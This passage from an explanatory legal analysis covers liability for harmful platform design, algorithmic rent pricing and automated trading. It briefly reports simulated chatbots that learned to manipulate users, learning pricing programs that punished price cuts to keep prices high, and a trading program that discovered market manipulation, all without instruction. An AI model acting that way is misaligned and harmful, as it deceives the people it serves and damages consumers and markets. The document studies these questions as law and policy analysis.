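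Both companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to end the case without a trial, and she refused in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). The remaining claims were negligence and negligent failure to warn. The companies relied mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Meta argued that Instagram's endless scroll had only led K.G.M. to content and that any harm came from the content. Kuhl answered that a feature that impels someone to keep watching can itself be a cause of harm. K.G.M. had testified that endless scrolling harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and Kuhl left the jury to decide whether that was true.

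Meta also argued that no warning would have helped, since K.G.M. hadn't read Instagram's terms of service. But her expert proposed large, prominent warnings rather than ones buried in the terms. Her mother, who later learned of the dangers from a television programme, testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known about them.

Kuhl's approach limited what K.G.M. could blame. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the jury instructions, under which the companies could be liable for harm from the "design or operation" of their platforms, but not for allowing users' content to appear or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M.

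The jury could not hold Meta liable for engagement ranking as such, because it is a way of recommending third-party content, although it is the part of the product that most clearly optimizes. The plaintiff's lawyers had also objected to recommendation systems that continuously select material to hold a user's attention, according to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. The jury could clearly consider features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, which deliver whatever the ranker has chosen.

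The trial lasted five weeks, and Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified. On 25 March 2026 the jury found for K.G.M. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta lists seven questions, and the jury answered yes to all of them:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
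3. Did Meta know, or should it reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors in foreseeable use?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming her?

The jury gave the same answers for YouTube. Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two sided with the companies. A civil verdict in California needs nine of twelve jurors.

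The jury did not decide whether social media platforms are products, although the privacy group EPIC, in *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case*, welcomed the verdict as in line with its view that they are. California's standard questions for a failure to warn, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability*, refer to a "product" and to its manufacturer, distributor or seller. The questions in K.G.M.'s case referred instead to a "platform" and a "platform designer or operator". Her claims required only that a company had been careless, so they avoided the dispute over whether an app is a product.

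The jury set compensation at $3 million and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta's share of the total was therefore $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

To award punitive damages, the jurors also had to find that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and on a second *Verdict Form* they recorded that K.G.M. had proved this by clear and convincing evidence. In California, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, even without a wish to injure anyone. This is close to what Critch and Russell call willful indifference. *Landmark $6 Million Verdict Holds Social Media Platforms Liable for Harm* (Nunez, Harper and German, 2026) reports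 that her lawyers used company documents and witnesses to show what the companies knew.

Punitive damages could discourage companies from studying their products' effects, because the studies create documents that later support such awards. A firm that does no studies can still be negligent for what it should have known, but a claimant will find it harder to prove conscious disregard.

### After the verdict

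On 9 June, Kuhl refused the companies' request to set aside the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She noted that Section 230 doesn't address a company's design choices and that the jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026).

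Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed less than a week later, on 13 July. The companies were to set out their arguments in later filings, but Meta's spokesperson had already said that K.G.M.'s legal theory was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment.

K.G.M.'s lawsuit was one of several test cases that lawyers use to estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Most of the others have ended in settlements. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers in line for trials either settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with every company it had sued. A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers known as S.J. and K.D.B., reached jury selection in late October, after TikTok and YouTube had settled. Meta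 settled with S.J. a few days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

The largest payments will go to governments. In August Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, and agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. The deal cut short a federal trial at which Zuckerberg was expected to testify, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), whose headline gave a slightly lower figure. A settlement sets no precedent, and companies sometimes settle claims they could have won, so the legal questions in K.G.M.'s appeal remain open despite these payments.

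### New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta under a consumer protection law, which let the state focus on what the company had told people. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook and for exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental harm (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). The jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation.

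In a second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta on 6 August to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people, and to change its platforms. The changes include fewer addictive features, better checks on users' ages, limits on how chatbots interact with children, and a cap on the hours that people under 17 can spend on the platforms (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

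The total of $942 million is about 1.6% of Meta's 2025 profit, or about six days of profit. A rule that cuts the hours teenagers spend online could cost the company more over time, because it limits what an engagement ranker is designed to increase.

This case is easy to confuse with another one in New Mexico. The other case concerned data privacy and the handling of hate speech, and in October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users, according to Claims Journal and PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

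### Is a design claim a content claim in disguise?

The companies' defence on causation is worth taking seriously because the research on teenagers is largely inconclusive. K.G.M. was exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, which can make mental illness more likely, and most children who use social media don't develop severe problems. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, quoted by Calvert, made both points.

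But K.G.M. did not have to prove that the platforms were the only cause. In a negligence case, a defendant is liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm (Thomson Reuters, 2026). A bad childhood and a badly designed app can both be substantial factors. The rule lets people whose injuries have several causes win compensation, but it also makes the verdict weak evidence about social media in general, as does the fact that the jury considered only one woman's history and split ten to two.

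The legal objection is to the distinction between design and content, which Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, calls "illusory" in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. He regards social media companies as publishers, and gathering, organising and delivering posts as parts of publishing. He expects claimants always to sue over design if that lets them get around Section 230. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) makes a similar case, though it calls Meta a terrible company that puts growth above its users' safety.

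The objection has some force, because an endless scroll can't do damage without posts that people want to see. But the scroll may also be necessary for the harm. If the same clips were shown ten at a time with a button to load more, a tired teenager would have repeated chances to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who scrolls on impulse can end up worse off even if every post is harmless. Kuhl was therefore right that a design feature can itself be a cause of harm, although she could not show that it acts alone.

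The line between design and content is much harder to hold for ranking. A pause button works the same way whatever the clip is about, but a ranker chooses the clip, so a claim that it chose badly is about the choice of content. Some courts may go further than Kuhl did. In *Massachusetts v. Meta*, a court read Section 230 as covering only claims that derive from the substance of what users post. A commentary, *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, objects that deciding when to deliver a post is as much a publishing decision as deciding whether to publish it.

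One answer to this comes from the purpose of Section 230. Another expert quoted in Scientific American says its core function was to spare online services the crushing burden of checking what their users post. A company can remove autoplay without checking any posts. It could also stop favoring posts that are predicted to draw comments without reading the posts or the comments, so on this argument the weights in a ranking formula might count as design too. K.G.M.'s jury never considered that, because its instructions ruled out recommendations.

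The First Amendment raises a separate problem. Meta argued that how it arranges other people's posts is its own protected expression, and the Supreme Court gave that argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, also quoted by Calvert, compares feeds to television series and novels that use cliffhangers to keep people watching and reading, and no one could sue a novelist for doing that.

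A cliffhanger is part of the story, but autoplay works the same way on every video, and Kuhl based the ruling on that difference. Companies also test feeds on millions of users and tailor them to each one, which novelists don't do with their books. This makes a feed more powerful, but the tailoring happens in the ranking, which is the part that most resembles an editor's judgement. If an appeals court decides that endless scrolling is also expression, K.G.M.'s theory will fail. If it agrees with Kuhl, Goldman expects that the industry will have to rebuild its core products, according to Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*.

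### The European route

European regulators can act without separating the harm caused by a platform's ranking algorithm from the harm caused by its infinite scroll. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include harm to minors, to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being, and platforms must examine their recommender systems as part of the assessment. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover without proving that any particular user fell ill.

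The Commission's first result on addictive design concerned TikTok Lite, an app launched in France and Spain that let users earn points by watching videos and exchange the points for rewards. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise not to bring it back legally binding.

The broader cases have moved more slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, partly over whether their designs encourage addictive behaviour in children. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users. It also said TikTok's tools for limiting screen time were too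 easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the finding, which it can contest before the Commission makes any final decision.

The legal test here is close to negligence, but a regulator applies it in advance. A platform breaks the law just by failing to look for a risk. People can also seek compensation for damage from a breach, but they would again have to prove that the breach caused it.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so the ban can apply even if the distortion was unintended. The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,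 whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply to techniques that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if that is not their objective. A ban limited to objectives might miss the chatbots in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' simulations, which learned to manipulate users although no developer had asked them to. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its provider intending it to, even though the word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require intent. They also give weight to whether the provider took reasonable steps to prevent such learning.

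An ordinary engagement feed would probably escape the ban. Autoplay is neither hidden nor deceptive, and a regulator would need to show that it impaired a decision rather than just tempting people to stay. The regulator would have a stronger case against a feed that had learned to steer particular users towards material that made them easier to predict, if it could prove that the feed did this.

The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for individuals. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It defines software as a product even when people use it over the internet, which settles for Europe a question that K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided. If a defective product injures someone, its maker is liable even if it was not at fault, and injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological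 health.

Even under liability without fault, the claimant must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. This resembles a design-defect claim more than strict liability for explosives. A breach of safety rules can help to prove a defect, so the Commission's cases might eventually help individual claimants. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they may presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, a presumption that a jury in Los Angeles did not have.

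Courts will still have to decide whether a harmful feed is defective software or software that delivered harmful information, because the directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of media files, from the definition of a product. That dispute is much the same as the one over Section 230. Courts will also have to decide when an app that its maker updates every week counts as a new product.

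The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so German drivers who paid too much for petrol and investors whose stop-loss orders sold near the bottom of the flash crash would have no claim under it.

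## Liability that turns on agreement or intent

Drivers who overpay for petrol have to rely on competition law, and investors who sell at the bottom of a crash have to rely on financial market rules. The best-known offences in both fields depend on agreement or intent. Price-fixing requires an agreement with someone else, and spoofing requires placing an order while intending to cancel it. Self-learning software can charge the same prices or place the same orders without anyone having agreed to or intended them.

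### Why a high price is not an offence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two gas station owners who phone each other and settle on a price commit a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. If each owner charges the same high price only because each expects the other to match any cut, neither has broken section 1. The Supreme Court called this tacit collusion in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) and said it was "not in itself unlawful".

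Someone who sues over similar prices therefore needs further evidence of an agreement, such as a suspicious meeting or a price rise that would have made no sense for a firm acting alone. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the complaint has had to describe some of that evidence. A federal judge will dismiss a complaint that describes only parallel behaviour, usually before the claimant has seen any of the defendants' internal documents.

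EU law is somewhat wider, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. The contact between them can be slight. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it. But the same court has long held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do or are likely to do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), it ruled that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

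The EU also has a rule against unfairly high prices, but it applies to dominant companies and regulators seldom use it. US law has no equivalent.

In 1962, the legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic reason for not prohibiting tacit collusion. A court that found two sellers guilty would have to tell them what to do differently. It could order each to ignore the other's likely reaction, which no sensible business can do, or set the price itself, which courts do badly. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that sellers can choose not to keep their prices high. In his view, a firm that raises its price hoping others will follow has made an offer, and the others accept it by following. Courts have mostly sided with Turner.

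Pricing software gives Posner's side a new argument. The economist Joseph Harrington pointed out in 2018 that a judge can test a program, though not a manager's thoughts, so the law could prohibit programs that punish price cuts. Such a ban might cover the Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied, since the researchers revealed the punishment by forcing a price cut. It would miss some of the models Tran and Yu trained, which kept prices high without punishing cuts.

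As the law stands, firms don't break section 1 or Article 101 when their programs separately learn to stop undercutting each other. The German petrol stations appear to fit this description, because no published evidence shows contact between their owners about prices or software. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability by blaming its algorithm, because the algorithm remains under its control. The firm is therefore responsible for what its program does, but it is liable only if the program took part in an infringement.

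One possible way round the problem in US law is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. It tried this against makers of petrol additives, but an appeals court overturned its order in 1984. The court wanted evidence that the companies had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked any legitimate business reason for their conduct. A station owner who buys software to earn more has an obvious business reason, so a test that didn't require an agreement would still depend on motive.

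### An agreement written in code

The example of poster shops whose owners agree to match prices resembles a real case. David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, agreed on prices with competitors in 2013 and wrote code that made his company's pricing software apply them. He pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

He had made the agreement before the program set any prices, and he would have been just as guilty if he had changed the prices by hand. The case was misuse in the ordinary sense, and it is the easiest kind of algorithmic pricing case to win.

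An agreement is harder to prove when competitors never talk to each other and all buy software from one company. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its contract with each customer as a spoke. Price-fixing normally also requires a rim, meaning an understanding among the customers themselves, which courts can infer. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking each to impose minimum ticket prices, and each letter named all eight recipients. The Supreme Court held that distributors who went along, knowing that the plan needed everyone, had joined a conspiracy, even without proof that they had spoken to each other.

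### The Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued Cendyn, whose software recommends room rates, and several hotels that used it. A federal judge dismissed the case because the guests did not adequately allege an agreement among the hotels. The hotels did not have to accept the recommendations, and the complaint did not allege that the software gave any hotel its rivals' confidential information.

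On appeal, the guests dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other. They argued instead that the hotels' software licences, taken together, restrained competition, because section 1 covers any contract that restrains trade and a licence is a contract. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that such a licence does not restrain how hotels compete for guests, even if prices rise after they start using the software.

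The ruling is sensible on the facts before the court. Hotels have long bought the same market reports and hired the same consultants, and a rule that made every shared supplier suspect would catch much ordinary business. But the court did not decide how the law treats a shared supplier that pools its customers' private data, which was the main allegation against RealPage.

### How RealPage's software allegedly raised rents

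RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US provider of software for setting rents in ordinary apartment buildings, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reported.

In the government's account, the two main products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, worked as follows.

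1. RealPage collected private records from the programs landlords use to run their buildings. These included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and forecasts of how many flats would be occupied.
2. It trained models on the records. One predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat, and two others predicted how likely a current tenant was to renew.
3. When a landlord ran the software, it combined those predictions with data from competing buildings and recommended a rent.
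4. Special rules called "guardrails" could override the ordinary calculation, in ways that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

The government also alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies and market trends at meetings RealPage hosted. A landlord could reject a recommendation. But according to Fisher's summary of the complaint in the American Antitrust Institute's (2026) comments to the Justice Department, RealPage made rejection slow and difficult and encouraged landlords to accept prices automatically.

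The Justice Department alleged under section 1 that landlords had agreed with RealPage to share and use sensitive data, and that they had agreed to use software designed to align their prices. As evidence that everyone involved understood the design, it quoted both RealPage and landlords saying that a rising tide raises all ships. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that honest competitors had no comparable store of private data.

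Neither section 1 theory requires proof that landlords met and chose a rent. The second theory resembles the argument that failed in *Gibson*, because it adds up the effects of many separate licences. The government's case was stronger than the hotel guests' because of the pooled data, the guardrails and the meetings. According to the law firm Freshfields, renters who brought their own class action went further and alleged a full hub-and-spoke conspiracy to fix rents.

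RealPage denied all of the allegations. Landlords do not have to follow its suggestions, as Fortune (2025) noted, and the company says that since 2024 its algorithm has not used one client's private data to set prices for another (CRE Daily's *Rent-Fixing Claims Drive Massive Settlements In RealPage Case*). The first point is the better legal defence, since a landlord who is free to ignore a price has not obviously agreed to charge it. It is weaker as an economic argument, because a high suggestion can raise the final price in a negotiation or a market even when people reject it, and the government alleged that RealPage's did. The 2024 change matters for whether a court should order the company to stop, but it does not help people who rented before then.

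### The Justice Department's settlement

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. It limits what the software may use and how it may behave:

| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No private data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
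| Geography | The three existing models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data may not go below the whole country |
| Software features | Landlords must be free to reject a price and must set their own terms for automatic acceptance; any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases |
| Surveys and meetings | No collecting rivals' private data by phone or e-mail for the pricing software, and no discussion of pricing strategies at meetings |
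| Supervision | A monitor for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months |

As an exception for new buildings, RealPage may borrow another owner's data from a different metropolitan area if the landlord has less than two years of records for the building and no comparable building elsewhere. It may not give the same borrowed data to two competing owners in one area.

RealPage consented to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without a trial, a ruling on any issue of fact or law, or any admission. It paid no damages and promised to cooperate in the government's case against the landlords.

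Fisher thinks the terms leave two gaps, one of which concerns data. The settlement restricts RealPage's use of private data much more than its collection. It also treats information that a landlord has gathered about rivals and typed in as a separate category, which Fisher says the software may still use. In a city with a handful of large landlords, that information could cover most of the market. The government says that recommendations will rest only on an owner's private data and public information, and that RealPage must tell landlords it isn't seeking their rivals' secrets. These two readings are hard to reconcile, and Fisher reasonably asked the government to clarify the wording.

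The other gap concerns shared pricing rules. Suppose RealPage used no private data and recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. A landlord charging $2,000 a month would see a suggestion of $2,400 and, knowing that competitors had probably received similar advice, could safely charge $2,200. If every landlord did the same, rents across the city would rise by 10%, even though nobody had shared private data or followed the recommendation. Fisher borrows from competition law the idea that common pricing rules can be illegal by themselves, but a claimant would still have to show that the landlords had agreed to share them, and *Gibson* makes that harder.

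The government told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns (Perlman (2026), *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon (2026), *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). A judge reviewing such a settlement asks whether it serves the public interest, so the approval was not a finding that RealPage had broken the law.

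### The renters' money and the claims still open

Landlords and property managers settled the renters' class action in two batches. The first had 26 settlements worth more than $141.8 million, including $50 million from Greystar, a large property manager. Eleven more landlords made 14 settlements in the spring of 2026, Multifamily Dive reported. The fund totals $359,925,000, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software at any time from October 2018 to November 2025.

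A federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements in the RealPage rent-pricing case in October 2026. The court found the settlements fair and dismissed the case against the defendants that had settled (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). RealPage is not on the list of those defendants. The companies that paid denied wrongdoing, and according to the claims website, the court has not decided who is right.

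In December 2023, the court refused to dismiss the renters' claims but dismissed a separate case by student renters (Foretek (2024), in *Judge Keeps RealPage Rent-Fixing MDL Alive*). At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they plausibly describe an offence. The Tennessee judge also chose the "rule of reason", under which renters would have had to prove that the arrangement did more harm than good. A year later, in a case against Yardi, another rent-software company, a federal judge in Seattle instead treated the alleged arrangement as price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its benefits. The RealPage settlements leave that disagreement unresolved.

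States and the District of Columbia have also brought claims. In July 2026, the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of the District, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They could not claim damages for residents, because the renters' settlements already covered those damages (Law360's case log *In re RealPage*). In October, he refused to let attorneys general join the settlement proceedings as parties but agreed to consider their objections (Law360, *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*).

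Nine states made separate deals with two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, for $7 million each. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) sets out LivCor's deal, again without any finding of liability. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states nothing to sue over. The states asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

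The District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million in September, but its case against RealPage and others continues (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). A judge cancelled the jury trial set for March 2027 (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). A verdict in one of these cases could provide the first finding on whether RealPage's customers agreed to anything unlawful.

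### What California and New York changed

California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents.

AB 325 defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, including public data, to recommend or influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was largely illegal already. It separately prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint under California's competition law must make an agreement plausible but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule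 out independent action.

New York changed more of what a claimant has to prove. Its law covers software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning it collects rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on such a recommendation. A company that supplies the software to help landlords avoid competing can also be liable.

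| Rule | What a claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement that restrains trade |
| AB 325, agreement | An agreement that involves a common pricing algorithm |
| AB 325, coercion | Someone who used or distributed the algorithm coerced another person into adopting its price |
| New York, landlords | The landlord knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software with a coordinating function |

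Liability under New York's law still depends on the landlord's state of mind, but the landlord need not have reached an understanding with anyone, as the Sherman Act requires. It is enough that the landlord knew, or recklessly ignored, what kind of software was giving the advice. A licence agreement and the vendor's sales brochure could provide much of the proof.

The hotel guests in *Gibson* would probably still have trouble in California. The hotels were free to reject Cendyn's prices, so a coercion claim would be weak unless "coerces", which the law does not define, were read to cover persistent nagging. A conspiracy claim would have a better chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. If it survived, the guests could ask for the hotels' e-mails.

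Neither law covers two stations that use separate programs. Even if a Californian station's program reads the price on the sign across the road, it isn't a common algorithm unless somebody else uses it too. If both stations bought the same software, AB 325's definition would cover it, but a driver would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. New York's approach would cover both stations if it applied to petrol and the supplier collected prices from each. The case would therefore depend on whether the German stations shared a supplier.

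New York's law also has a drawback, because it makes no exception for software that uses only public data, even if the software helps rents fall in a downturn. RealPage sued the state in November 2025, arguing that the law unconstitutionally restricts speech by prohibiting advice based on public information. A narrower ban on using rivals' private data would avoid most of that objection but would not address Fisher's 20% example.

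Other governments have passed narrower laws. Connecticut's restrictions on rent-setting software that uses competitors' nonpublic data took effect at the start of 2026, and at least nine US cities had adopted limits on rent software by the time the first landlords settled, according to CRE Daily.

The Justice Department has moved in the same direction through settlements. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a Texas landlord, prohibits the company from using outside software that was trained on other owners' private data or that has a built-in price floor. Willow Bridge must obtain a certificate of compliance from most vendors. The judgment also bars Willow Bridge from agreeing with another landlord, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product. Since tacit collusion on prices is lawful, this last term restricts Willow Bridge's choice of software in a way that the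 Sherman Act does not clearly restrict everyone else's.

Another paragraph loosens the restrictions by allowing Willow Bridge to use any product that meets the terms of RealPage's settlement. Those terms let RealPage train its models on other landlords' data once the data is a year old.

### Sarao and the intent to cancel

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Traders often cancel orders without having planned to, usually because the price has moved. Two traders could each offer 2,000 contracts and withdraw the offer ten seconds later, leaving identical records, but only the one who never meant to sell would be guilty of spoofing.

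Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one count of wire fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. Congress had banned spoofing by name in July 2010, two months after the flash crash, so the spoofing count could cover only trading after the ban. The fraud count covered a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014. Sarao gave up about $12.9 million in profits and faced a further civil penalty of about $25.7 million. In January 2020, after he cooperated with prosecutors, a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

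To convict him, prosecutors had to prove what he meant to do with his orders. He would have been just as guilty if the market had stayed calm all day, so his conviction does not establish who caused the crash.

The design of a program can reveal its owner's intent. At the first criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, the programmer who built Michael Coscia's software testified that Coscia wanted large orders that would act as decoys and avoid being filled. The jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

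The developer's own intent is harder to establish. Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written a later trading program for Sarao, with helping him spoof. One of the program's features kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue, where they were least likely to trade. Thakkar said he had only built what a customer ordered. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

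If a program learned to spoof on its own, prosecutors would have neither kind of evidence. Suppose a firm trains a trading program on profit alone. By trial and error, the program learns that it earns more when it places a large sell order a few ticks above the market, buys at the lower price that follows, and withdraws the order. Nobody asked for decoy orders, and the code contains no instruction to place them. In a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, a learning program in an artificial market discovered manipulation as a profitable strategy without being instructed to use it, which shows that this is possible in principle.

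Once the firm's staff noticed the pattern and left the program running, a prosecutor could argue that they now intended the cancellations. A separate US rule against manipulation covers reckless conduct, and futures firms must supervise their trading diligently. The presumption of intent that Ayres and Balkin propose would extend liability further. But a firm that didn't look for the pattern, in a field where learned spoofing was still a novelty, would have a good defence to a criminal charge.

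EU law depends less on intent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A regulator can fine a firm for such an order without proving intent, although EU law requires member countries to make manipulation a crime only when it is intentional.

### Knight and the duty to have controls

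The SEC needed no evidence of intent to penalise Knight Capital for its faulty update. It relied on the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which requires brokers that can send orders directly to a stock exchange to have controls reasonably designed to limit the financial and legal risks of doing so. The controls must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that appear to be mistakes, before they reach the exchange. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

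Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight also lacked adequate written procedures for installing new code. In 2013 it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

Under the rule, the SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight had meant to disrupt the market or foreseen the failure, or even that any other investor had lost money. A firm with the same weak controls would have been breaking the rule even before any accident occurred.

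British regulators used similar duties after a crash in which one bank's order did push prices down. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. Some share indices briefly fell sharply. In 2024 two regulators fined the bank a total of about £62 million for its weak controls. The trader had made a mistake, but the regulators did not have to decide whether the algorithm had also malfunctioned.

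### Nobody answered for the interaction in 2010

No regulator is known to have penalised the mutual fund, its broker or the high-frequency traders for their part in the flash crash. Sarao is the only person convicted of a crime connected with the crash.

An order that ignores price is not fraudulent. The traders who resold the fund's contracts had not agreed to act together or planned to mislead anyone. An investor suing for negligence would have had to show that one of these firms owed a duty of care to strangers in the market, and courts rarely recognise such a duty for purely financial loss.

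The market access rule would not have filled the gap. The SEC proposed it in January 2010 but did not adopt it until that November. It also covers shares and other securities, while the fund was selling futures. The CFTC proposed detailed controls for automated futures trading in 2015, but abandoned them in 2020 in favour of general principles that require exchanges to have rules for preventing and limiting disruptions.

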